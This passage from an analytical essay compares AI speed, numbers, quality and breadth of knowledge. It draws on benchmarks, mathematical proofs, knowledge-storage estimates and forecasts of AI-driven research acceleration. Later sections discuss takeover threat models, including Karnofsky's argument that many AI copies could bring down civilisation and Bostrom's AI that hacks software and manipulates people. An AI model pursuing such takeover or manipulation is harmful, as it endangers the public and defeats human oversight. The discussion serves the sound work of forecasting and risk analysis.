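But winning one tournament is weak evidence of being the best forecaster. If 50 entrants were equally good and ten of them were AI systems, an AI would win one tournament in five by luck alone. Entrants also decide for themselves whether to take part, so the best human forecasters may not have competed. Repeated wins against an invited group of top forecasters would be much more convincing.

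### Professional work

Two well-known tests of professional work seem to contradict each other. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a piece of AI work with one by an experienced person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71 percent of these comparisons. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, and as of October 2025 the best agent had completed only 2.5 percent of them. Newer models are better than both GPT-5.2 and that agent, but the gap between the two results still needs explaining.

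Much of the gap between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the size of the job. GDPval's tasks are fairly self-contained and come with the necessary files, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole projects. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the AI's work on each part beats a professional's 70 percent of the time but is unusable 20 percent of the time. If one unusable part ruins the project and failures are independent, the AI would complete only about 11 percent of such projects, and about 1 percent of those with 20 parts, even though it usually does each part better than the professional.

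The tests also use different standards. GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, and OpenAI's figure counts ties, so a model that only tied with the professionals every time would score 100 percent. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Many of its projects involve video, design or 3D models, which language models handle less well than documents and spreadsheets.

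GDPval's blind judging is close to a fair comparison, but its professionals are experienced, not the leaders of their fields. A high score is evidence that a model is better than a typical professional at a well-specified assignment. The Remote Labor Index shows that this doesn't make the model a substitute for a professional. OpenAI describes Astra as state of the art in professional work, but that phrase normally compares a model with other models, not with people.

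### Which fields have evidence for what

| Field | Better than a typical professional | Better than the best people | Beyond what people could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | yes, at proving given statements | on some famous problems, in some cases with expert guidance | suggested but not shown |
| Laboratory science | disputed | no good evidence | no good evidence |
| AI research | in much of the engineering | no good evidence | no good evidence |
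| Persuasion | yes, against canvassers | some evidence, against debate champions | no good evidence |
| Forecasting | probably | one tournament win | no good evidence |
| Professional work | on self-contained assignments, but not whole projects | no good evidence | no good evidence |

Mathematics is the only field with a serious case that models surpass top experts on open-ended work, and even there the human record is a reason for caution. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof solves the first half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

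The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that he believed ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof needed more people of Balaban's ability rather than greater ability, and the model's advantage was numbers or speed.

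The Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be a similar case. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo's former adviser, Brian Conrad, said it was credible and had no major gaps. Readers using AI soon reported possible problems, and nobody yet knows whether Masullo can fix them. If he can, one person will have proved the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's contribution will have been to help someone else prove it in months.

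The length of Alpöge's proof doesn't settle whether models surpass top experts. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 50 pages every working day would take a mathematician about 20 years, so no one could have produced them alone in a normal career. But a large enough group might have, and the shorter versions may show that the essential ideas take up far less space.

The best candidate for something people would never have found on their own is an object that Claude helped Alpöge discover. Its existence was ruled out in an influential 1996 paper that is now thought to be mistaken. One mathematician told Quanta Magazine that if AI had not found it, everyone might have died without knowing the answer. But if people didn't look because of a wrong belief, that doesn't show they were unable to find it, and a sceptical graduate student could have had the same success.

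In nearly all of these cases, people also chose the question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the right intermediate statement than to prove it. To test how well models choose questions, researchers could ask both models and leading mathematicians to propose new problems. Several years later, specialists who don't know each problem's source could judge which were worth posing.

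## Breadth of knowledge as a separate advantage

Few leading mathematicians could also translate an inscription on a Roman tombstone or describe the bones of a hummingbird. A language model can attempt questions in all three fields, and so can every copy of it, because its knowledge is stored in parameters that all the copies share.

### How one model learns thousands of subjects

Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A person who reads 5 tokens a second for eight hours a day would read about 3.7 billion tokens in 70 years, so reading the whole training text would take about 4,100 such lifetimes. It would take between 2,900 and 5,100 lifetimes at 4 to 7 tokens a second, the range given earlier for human reading speed.

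A model learns all its subjects together, by predicting text. Storing the capital of Mongolia, for example, helps it predict the text of an atlas. Training on a chemistry paper adjusts the same parameters as training on a court judgment. Earlier research summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) suggests that the feedforward parts of the layers work somewhat like a lookup table. The words "the capital of Mongolia" activate numbers that make "Ulaanbaatar" a likely continuation.

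Researchers have measured how much information language models can store per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models stored 2 bits per parameter when trained on controlled collections of simple facts, such as a country and its capital. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small models that memorised random labels.

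| Estimate | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.8 | 7 gigabytes |
| *Physics of Language Models* | simple facts | 2 | 17.5 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | random data | 3.6 | 31.5 gigabytes |

At 17 bits per token, Llama's training text would take about 32,000 gigabytes. Even the highest estimate of how much the model can store is only about a thousandth of that. Text compresses well, but a model still has to lose most of the detail.

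### What models recall poorly

Li, of the company Pine AI, tested 201 models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The questions ask for facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened. Some ask for a computer scientist's research area and one real piece of their work.

GPT-5.5 answered an average of 82.6 percent of questions correctly across the tiers. In the sixth tier it scored 67 percent, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5 and 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. In the seventh, the best models got only about 22 to 28 percent right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. But this tier was bound to produce low scores because it consists mostly of questions that all six of Li's reference models had missed. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 12 points lower overall than Opus 4.6, which Li attributes largely to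 the newer model refusing more often.

Wrong answers can look as convincing as right ones. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly reported that students at Li's university ran a hacking contest, but it invented the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from a single year.

Larger models store more knowledge. In Li's tests, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. In sparse models, the total number of parameters predicted the score much better than the number of active parameters. A sparse model's speed depends largely on its active parameters, so a developer can broaden its knowledge without slowing it down in proportion, as long as the chips have enough memory.

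Letting a model reason first raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and made no difference in the hardest tier. Smaller and smaller models have become able to reason well, but Li found no significant sign that models came to store more obscure facts for their size between 2023 and 2026. A small model that matches last year's leading model in mathematics therefore probably knows fewer facts. This matters less for facts that a model can look up.

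### Tests across many subjects

MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. By early 2025, leading models scored over 90 percent. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is harder and covers only science. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* describes the best models as matching or exceeding people on both tests, which makes the tests poor measures of further progress.

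Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built a replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Each question has one answer that is easy to verify but hard to find quickly online. The Roman inscription and the hummingbird bones come from this exam. The organisers rejected questions that existing models could answer, which partly explains why the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored only 8.3 percent.

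Scores then rose quickly. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3 percent, according to *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026). A month later, Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 48.4 percent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Much stronger models have appeared since. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original exam as a legacy test, alongside GPQA Diamond and a harder version of MMLU. Artificial Analysis' main index used a version of the exam called HLE-Diamond.

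The total score only partly measures breadth, because 41 percent of the questions are mathematics. A model that answered every mathematics question correctly and no others would have outscored every other model in January 2026.

Live Science reports that human experts score around 90 percent in their own fields. Suppose an exam covers 100 subjects equally, and a specialist answers 90 percent of the questions correctly in one subject and 5 percent in the rest, for a total of about 6 percent. A model that scores 48 percent in every subject would answer about eight times as many questions correctly overall, but would score lower than the relevant specialist in each subject. A panel of 100 specialists, one for each subject, would score 90 percent.

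A high score on such an exam doesn't show that a model can do research either. Scale AI says this about its own test, which has only closed questions with known answers. Models can also fail at tasks any specialist finds trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs in a picture. The top five succeeded 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task.

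### A panel of specialists in one copy

Breadth of knowledge doesn't fit neatly into speed, numbers or quality. Running a model faster doesn't broaden its knowledge, and neither does running more copies, because every copy has the same knowledge. A quality advantage means doing work that the best people couldn't do even with more colleagues. Breadth doesn't automatically meet that standard, because a large enough panel of specialists would know at least as much.

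Breadth of knowledge is closest to a collective advantage within a single copy of a model. A hospital needs dozens of specialists to cover the fields in one model's training data, and they spend part of their time explaining things to each other. A single model doesn't need to do this. It can apply a statistical method from economics to a problem in ecology without having to find an economist, agree on how to share credit or learn new vocabulary.

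The saving grows with the number of fields. Suppose 1,000 specialists looked for useful links between every pair of their subjects, and each pair needed a week together. Even with 500 pairs meeting at once, this would take 999 weeks, or about 19 years, and leave the specialists no time for their own research. Real researchers meet only a few of the people who might help them. If an idea depends on two fields whose specialists would never have met, an AI that knows both could find it when people would not have done so in practice. Breadth would then begin to count as a quality advantage.

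A human panel does have some strengths that a model lacks. Its members disagree, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Panelists also know things that nobody has written down, such as why a laboratory procedure keeps failing.

### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) explains why breadth might matter so much for research. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Both reduce what one person can invent alone, so research depends more on teams, and economic growth may suffer.

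If reaching the frontier of any field takes six years of study, and a career, including study, lasts from age 18 to 65, somebody who masters one field has 41 years left for research. Mastering four leaves 23 years, and mastering eight would take longer than the career. If the frontier moves so that each field takes 12 years, mastering even four would take longer than the career.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) tested six predictions of this theory on data about individual inventors and found evidence for all of them. The theory also fits the rise in academic collaboration and in the time doctorates take.

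A model avoids most of this burden. Its training covers every field at once, and the developer pays for that training once per model, whereas each human researcher has to be trained separately. As knowledge accumulates, the training text gets longer, but copies of the model don't lose working time to learning it.

How much this would speed up research depends on whether the burden of knowledge is what slows it down. *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes that explanation. Research might yield less for the same effort because new ideas have become harder to turn into products, or because scientific institutions waste the extra money they receive. A model that had read everything would do little to solve either problem.

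### Patel's puzzle

If breadth is so useful, models should have been making discoveries for years. Patel raised this objection with Amodei in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview from August 2023. Patel said that models had memorised nearly the whole body of human knowledge but had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

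Amodei said he didn't really have an answer, but suspected that the models weren't yet skilled enough. They could make the connections an ordinary person would make, and they knew more than any person, but a discovery might need both wide knowledge and considerable skill. He expected biology to benefit early, because progress there depends more on knowing many facts than on finding a formula.

The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections but nobody had asked them. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), he was less sure and reported that Patel had still not heard a good answer.

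*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, offers two other explanations. One is that models don't learn from their own thoughts. People with severe amnesia have a similar problem, and none of them is known to have produced a major new idea. The other is that models think only when given a task, whereas people's minds wander, and they sometimes connect two things they weren't trying to connect.

Gwern proposes giving models a substitute for daydreaming. A program would pick two stored ideas at random and ask the model for a link between them. The program would then use a second prompt to judge whether the link was new and useful, and add the best links to the store for later combinations. Almost every pair would be worthless, so Gwern guesses the search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight.

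The compute needed to generate the links depends on how finely the program divides knowledge. Ten thousand ideas form about 50 million pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, trying them all means generating 50 billion tokens, which takes about a thousandth of the compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens. A million ideas form 500 billion pairs, and trying each once takes about 11 times that training compute.

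As with repeated attempts at one problem, judging the results may be harder than producing them. If one in a million of the 50 million links is valuable and the judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest, somebody has to find 50 good links among 500,000 bad ones. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

Sean Goedecke considers two more explanations. One is that models may need to carry out physical experiments, though he points out that this wouldn't explain a lack of progress in mathematics. The other is that perhaps nobody had built good software for having ideas, as companies had for writing code.

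The mathematical results of 2026 support Amodei's explanation best. Models had broad knowledge for years before the discoveries, which came when their skill improved. The results are also evidence that fixed parameters are not an absolute barrier to discovery, since models can now find new proofs without learning permanently from their work. But people usually chose the problems, whereas Patel's imagined reader notices a cure without being asked to find one. There is still very little evidence of models doing that.

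His puzzle also assumes that a person who knew so much would notice many useful connections, which nobody can test. Such connections may be hard to see even when all the facts are known. People looked at maps of the Atlantic for centuries before continental drift became a serious theory, and breeders had long selected animals for useful traits before Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection.

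### Finding connections and making them

Suppose one paper shows that a drug lowers the level of a protein, and another shows that the protein worsens a disease. If a model finds a forgotten third paper that proposes the drug for that disease, it has found a known connection. If no such paper exists and the model proposes the drug itself, it has made a new connection, though doctors still have to test whether the treatment works.

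In 2025, GPT-5 found existing solutions to Erdős problems that had been forgotten. This was useful because the person keeping the list of open problems had missed them. Breadth of knowledge helps a great deal with this kind of search, since an old solution may use different terms or appear in a journal from another field.

It is often hard to tell whether a model has made a new connection or repeated one it has already seen. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (2025) raises the same problem with test scores, which may rise because a model has already seen the questions. In one disputed case, José Penadés, who studies drug-resistant bacteria, reported that an AI system took two days to reach a hypothesis his team had spent years establishing. It also offered four others, including one the team had never considered. The team's earlier papers may have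 contained part of the first hypothesis. The one they had never considered is a better candidate for a new connection, but only if it survives an experiment.

Models can also apply ideas from one field to another when someone suggests which field to draw on. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz asked OpenAI's o1-pro how to stop immune cells from becoming exhausted while fighting tumours, and told it to draw on battle royale games, in which players face growing threats until one is left. The model suggested that current therapies might stimulate the cells too often. Unutmaz considered the idea remarkable, but this is one specialist's opinion of an untested proposal, and he had chosen both fields himself.

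The best controlled evidence comes from predicting results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) uses a test called BrainBench. The task is to pick the genuine abstract of a study over a version with a changed result, such as an increase instead of a decrease. Models did better than 171 neuroscience experts.

The models' lead is more likely to come from wider reading than from recognising another model's writing. A result's plausibility depends on thousands of earlier studies, and no neuroscientist has read them all. Some of the false versions came from GPT-4, but *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the models' lead was larger on the versions written by neuroscientists.

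In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared forecasts of the effects found in one large behavioural science experiment. GPT-4 did about as well as a panel of 119 experts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. These results come from a single study.

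In both tests, people had already chosen the question and run the experiment, so the models made no discoveries. A model that predicts results well could still help with the hardest part of Gwern's proposal by discarding many bad ideas before anyone spent time or money testing them. But it would need to be far more accurate than BrainBench requires, because choosing between two abstracts, one of which is certainly true, is much easier than finding the one good idea in a million.

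## Arguments about which advantage comes first

The usual argument that speed and numbers come first is that copying a system takes less time than improving it. Once a system can do a person's job, the developer can load copies onto chips it already has within days or weeks. Building a system that does the job better than anyone alive takes further research, perhaps years. In the meantime, there would be a great many AI workers that were no better than good human ones.

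The online post *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* predicts that large numbers of such systems will change the world before any system is broadly superior to human experts. It bases this on an estimate that if a training run had used a large fraction of the world's AI chips, the same budget could generate at least 20 million tokens a second, enough for 200,000 copies at 100 tokens a second or 2 million at 10.

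The argument has three premises:

- AI reaches human level on most tasks at about the same time.
- It is cheap to run when it gets there.
- Each copy can do a person's whole job, so more copies mean more finished work.

### Superhuman at some tasks before competent at others

Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies assumes a single system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. Models improve much less evenly across tasks. GPT-6 Astra settled five of Erdős's problems that specialists had failed to solve, but two months later a newer version still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

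Suppose a job needs ten skills, and an AI system improves by one step a year in each. Its best skill is five steps ahead of its worst, and the best people are two steps above an ordinary professional. The system can do the whole job only when its worst skill reaches the professional's level. By then, its best skill will have been ahead of the best people for three years.

Some superhuman quality therefore comes before general competence. The argument that numbers come first still supports the broader claim that AI will be numerous before it is better than the best people at most intellectual work. But the first AI employees would be far better than anyone at parts of the job, so they wouldn't simply be a large number of ordinary workers. A developer can also copy a narrow skill as easily as a general one, so a superhuman theorem-prover can be numerous from the start.

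### Few copies of the best model, many of an older one

In his essay for Forethought, Ord challenged the second premise by suggesting that the first human-level systems may be few and expensive. If recent price trends continue, a 100-fold cost disadvantage would last about two to three years. Over that time, at 15 points a year, the best models would gain 30 to 45 points on Epoch AI's index, comparable to the 37-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Astra.

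A gain that large might take the best models past the best people. If so, a few superhuman systems would exist before human-level ones became plentiful, the reverse of the usual order. The newer systems would probably also be expensive, so a developer might always have few copies of its best model and many of an older one.

A forecast's definitions can hide a period when AI can code as well as humans but is too expensive to run in large numbers. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has since adopted a milestone called the "automated coder", which a system reaches only if it is also efficient enough to run. If a system could do the work at great expense in 2031 but cheaply only in 2035, the group would date the milestone to 2035. Human-level coding and large numbers would then appear to arrive together, because the years of scarce, expensive ability come before the milestone.

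### A million copies stuck at the same step

When one member of a human team can't do something, another often can. Copies of a model all lack the same skills, so if one copy has no chance of completing an essential step, a million copies have no chance either. The most discussed example of a missing skill is learning on the job.

Until developers add the missing skill to the model, people have to do the work that requires it. If people must do 5 percent of every job, a company with 10,000 employees can finish the work of at most 200,000 people, however many copies of the model it runs. If the human share falls to 1 percent, the limit rises to 1 million. While people are still needed for part of each job, a small improvement in the model can increase the company's output more than a large purchase of chips.

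By the same arithmetic, the number of useful copies could grow suddenly. When a developer adds the missing skill to the model, every copy gains it, and people no longer limit how many copies the developer can use.

### Whether numbers are enough

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that numbers alone would make AI dangerous. He contrasts this with Bostrom's picture of an AI system with "cognitive superpowers", which could break into software around the world, manipulate people and design new weapons. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them even if none was cleverer than our own experts.

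80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Karnofsky, summarises his view as involving tens or even hundreds of billions of human-level machines, which could then do most of the world's thinking. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, written from a non-specialist's perspective, also finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that such large numbers are critical to it. If that is right, Karnofsky's conclusion needs fewer copies than his essay assumes, and errors in the copy estimates matter less.

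Amodei expects the same system to have all three advantages. His "country of geniuses" would consist of many fast copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The three advantages could arrive together because a developer can copy a brilliant model as easily as a mediocre one. The copying argument therefore implies only that numbers won't lag far behind ability. It implies a period of many ordinary AI workers only if models stay near the human level for some time.

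Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that speed and numbers will come before quality. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he points out that AlphaZero passed everything people knew about the game Go after about a day of self-play, without slowing down at the human level. He has also long argued from evolution that small improvements in a mind can matter enormously. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees', but no number of chimpanzees could have built a spacecraft.

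Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games and get an exact result from each one. Language models have taken longer to cross the human range. In mathematics, the best model of mid-2024 scored 7 percent on a mock competition, and by late 2026 models were helping to prove famous conjectures. Two years is far longer than it takes to copy a model, so in mathematics the advantage in numbers came before the advantage in quality, but it is short compared with the time most organisations need to change how they work.

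*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a human example of quality beating numbers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. The example is weaker than it looks, because voting on every move is a poor way to divide work or follow a plan, and the same players might have played better if they had been better organised.

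### Does AI research labour grow 25-fold a year?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a well-known numerical case for the importance of numbers. They measure AI research effort by how many remote human researchers would be needed to make the same contribution. According to a chart in the web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. The 25-fold figure has two parts:

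10 (fall in the cost of running a model of fixed ability) × 2.5 (growth in computing power for running models) = 25

The tenfold fall is based on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a model that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, cost about $0.04. The 2.5-fold growth is a rough estimate based mainly on the stock of Nvidia chips, with AI companies' revenue as a check.

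The paper says that AI labour is growing over 500 times faster than human labour. That figure compares yearly percentage growth, and the ratio depends on the period chosen. Over a month, it is about 94. Doubling times avoid this problem, and at these rates AI labour doubles every 2.6 months and human labour every 18 years, which makes AI labour's growth about 80 times as fast.

A more serious objection is that the paper multiplies gains in quality by gains in number. Developers can use an improvement in training to make a model of the same ability cheaper, or to make a better model at the same cost, but they can't get the full benefit both ways. The 25-fold figure avoids double counting by assuming that they use the whole improvement to make models cheaper. If they used all of it to make models better, the number of copies would grow only 2.5-fold a year. The chart therefore doesn't show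 the number of researchers growing 25-fold a year while each one also gets cleverer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this assumption and think it makes the estimate conservative, because exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues, so better models may be worth more than extra copies. They may be right, but the comparison requires knowing how many extra copies a given improvement in quality is worth. Nobody has a reliable figure for this, and none exists for problems that no number of weaker researchers could solve.

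The objection applies more strongly to their larger figures. They raise 25-fold to 75-fold by including a threefold yearly gain from better ways of using trained models, such as tools, prompts and surrounding software. But many of these methods make a model reason for longer, which leaves fewer chips for other copies.

They also project that AI research effort could grow 100-billion-fold over a decade. This figure is the product of 10,000 times as much training compute, 1,000 times better training methods and 10,000 times as much computing power for running models. Counting the whole product as extra researchers requires assuming that ten million times as much effective training lets a model of fixed ability run on one ten-millionth of the computing power.

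A footnote in the paper implies a much smaller saving. Developers normally shrink a model's training data in proportion to its size, so a model half the size takes about a quarter of the training compute. Halving running costs therefore takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. By that rule, the paper's tenfold yearly gain in training efficiency cuts running costs only 3.2-fold, close to the threefold gain from models and software that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Forethought's report on automated AI research, published the same month as the paper, concludes that efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a fourfold gain each year.

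The 2.5-fold figure for computing power, however, now looks low. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had grown 4.1-fold a year. The table combines each estimate of efficiency with both hardware figures.

| Yearly fall in the cost of running a model of fixed ability | Growth in copies with 2.5-fold hardware growth | Growth in copies with 4.1-fold hardware growth |
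|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, from prices | 25-fold | 41-fold |
| 4-fold, from Forethought's doubling time | 10-fold | 16-fold |
| 3.2-fold, from the footnote's rule | 8-fold | 13-fold |

Even the lowest figure is vastly faster than the growth in human researchers. If AI and human research effort were equal, 25-fold growth in AI effort over a year would make total effort 13 times as large, and 8-fold growth would make it 4.5 times as large. In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter who was apparently one of its authors argued that this growth in quantity would speed up technology even if AI never became smarter than people, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact rate.

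The argument depends on AI being able to do every part of research, because if people still had to do some parts, they would limit how many copies are useful. The paper also assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers, though it acknowledges that this is debatable. If effort instead grows with the square root of their number (λ = 0.5), 25 times as many researchers would make progress only five times as fast. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it includes AI's gains from better chips and methods but counts human researchers only by headcount, although they also get better computers and AI assistants.

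### How numbers could bring quality forward

A developer with a large number of human-level AI researchers would probably use many of them to improve AI. Suppose it would normally take three years to get from human-level systems to systems better than the best people, and two years for employers elsewhere to put a million copies of the human-level systems to work. If the AI researchers double the pace of progress, the better systems arrive after 18 months. Everyone outside the company would then get superhuman quality before large-scale AI labour, even though the company itself had the numbers first.

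The AI 2027 forecast, published in April 2025, follows this pattern. The progress multiplier in the table is how many times faster AI makes AI research.

| Quarter of 2027 | Best system | Copies used for research | Tokens a second per copy | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | superhuman coder | 300,000 | 230 | 4 |
| Second | superhuman coder | 400,000 | 290 | 10 |
| Third | superhuman AI researcher | 500,000 | 360 | 50 |
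| Fourth | superintelligence | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 |

The company delays releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research. The share of its computing power used to serve customers falls from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent at the end of 2027, though the total amount still grows.

Speed and numbers explain little of the rise in the multiplier. Between the first and last quarters, the copies' combined token output grows 3.7-fold and the computing power for experiments about 5.4-fold. Even if progress rose in full proportion to both, it would be only 20 times as fast, but the multiplier rises 500-fold. The remaining factor of 25 has to come from better thinking. In this forecast, having many fast coders starts the acceleration, and improvements in quality soon become the main driver. Developers also favour speed over numbers from 2028 in the forecast, because extra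 copies add less and less.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow this process down. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of this computing power, not researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models, who guessed that ten times as much computing would make the programme about five times as fast. In a simple model, progress would then grow with computing raised to the power of 0.7. If research labour has the remaining exponent of 0.3, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about eight times as fast. The first exponent rests on one person's guess and the second is an assumption, but the result is far from AI 2027's multipliers.

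Forethought adds that training each new generation of AI models can take months, no matter how many researchers are waiting for it. More efficient methods could shorten both training and experiments.

The process could also fade out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, which saved researchers trips to the library. Some of those researchers worked at Xerox, so the machine slightly sped up work on the next photocopier, but the effect soon died away. AI has much more room to improve itself. They estimate that language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. They think AI-driven software research is about as likely as not to keep accelerating.

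Extra researchers could also increase the number of AIs rather than their quality, by finding ways to run more copies on the same chips, as Karnofsky expects. A company can easily check such efficiency gains by testing whether a cheaper model gets the same scores. New abilities are harder to measure, although Forethought argues that they have done more than efficiency to make AI useful. A large AI workforce might therefore increase its own numbers for some time before it produced anything better than the best people.

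The strongest sign of such a feedback loop at a laboratory is METR's estimate in November 2026 that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The estimate doesn't separate the effects of many copies, better copies, and people using either. Other evidence, such as the two machine-learning papers that agents wrote and the original authors rejected, suggests that AI helps mostly with engineering.

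Released models don't yet show a new acceleration on Epoch AI's index. Because a model reflects research from well before its release, a recent doubling would take time to show up in the index. If the doubling is real, lasts and carries over to the index, Anthropic's models should start gaining closer to 30 points a year than 15.
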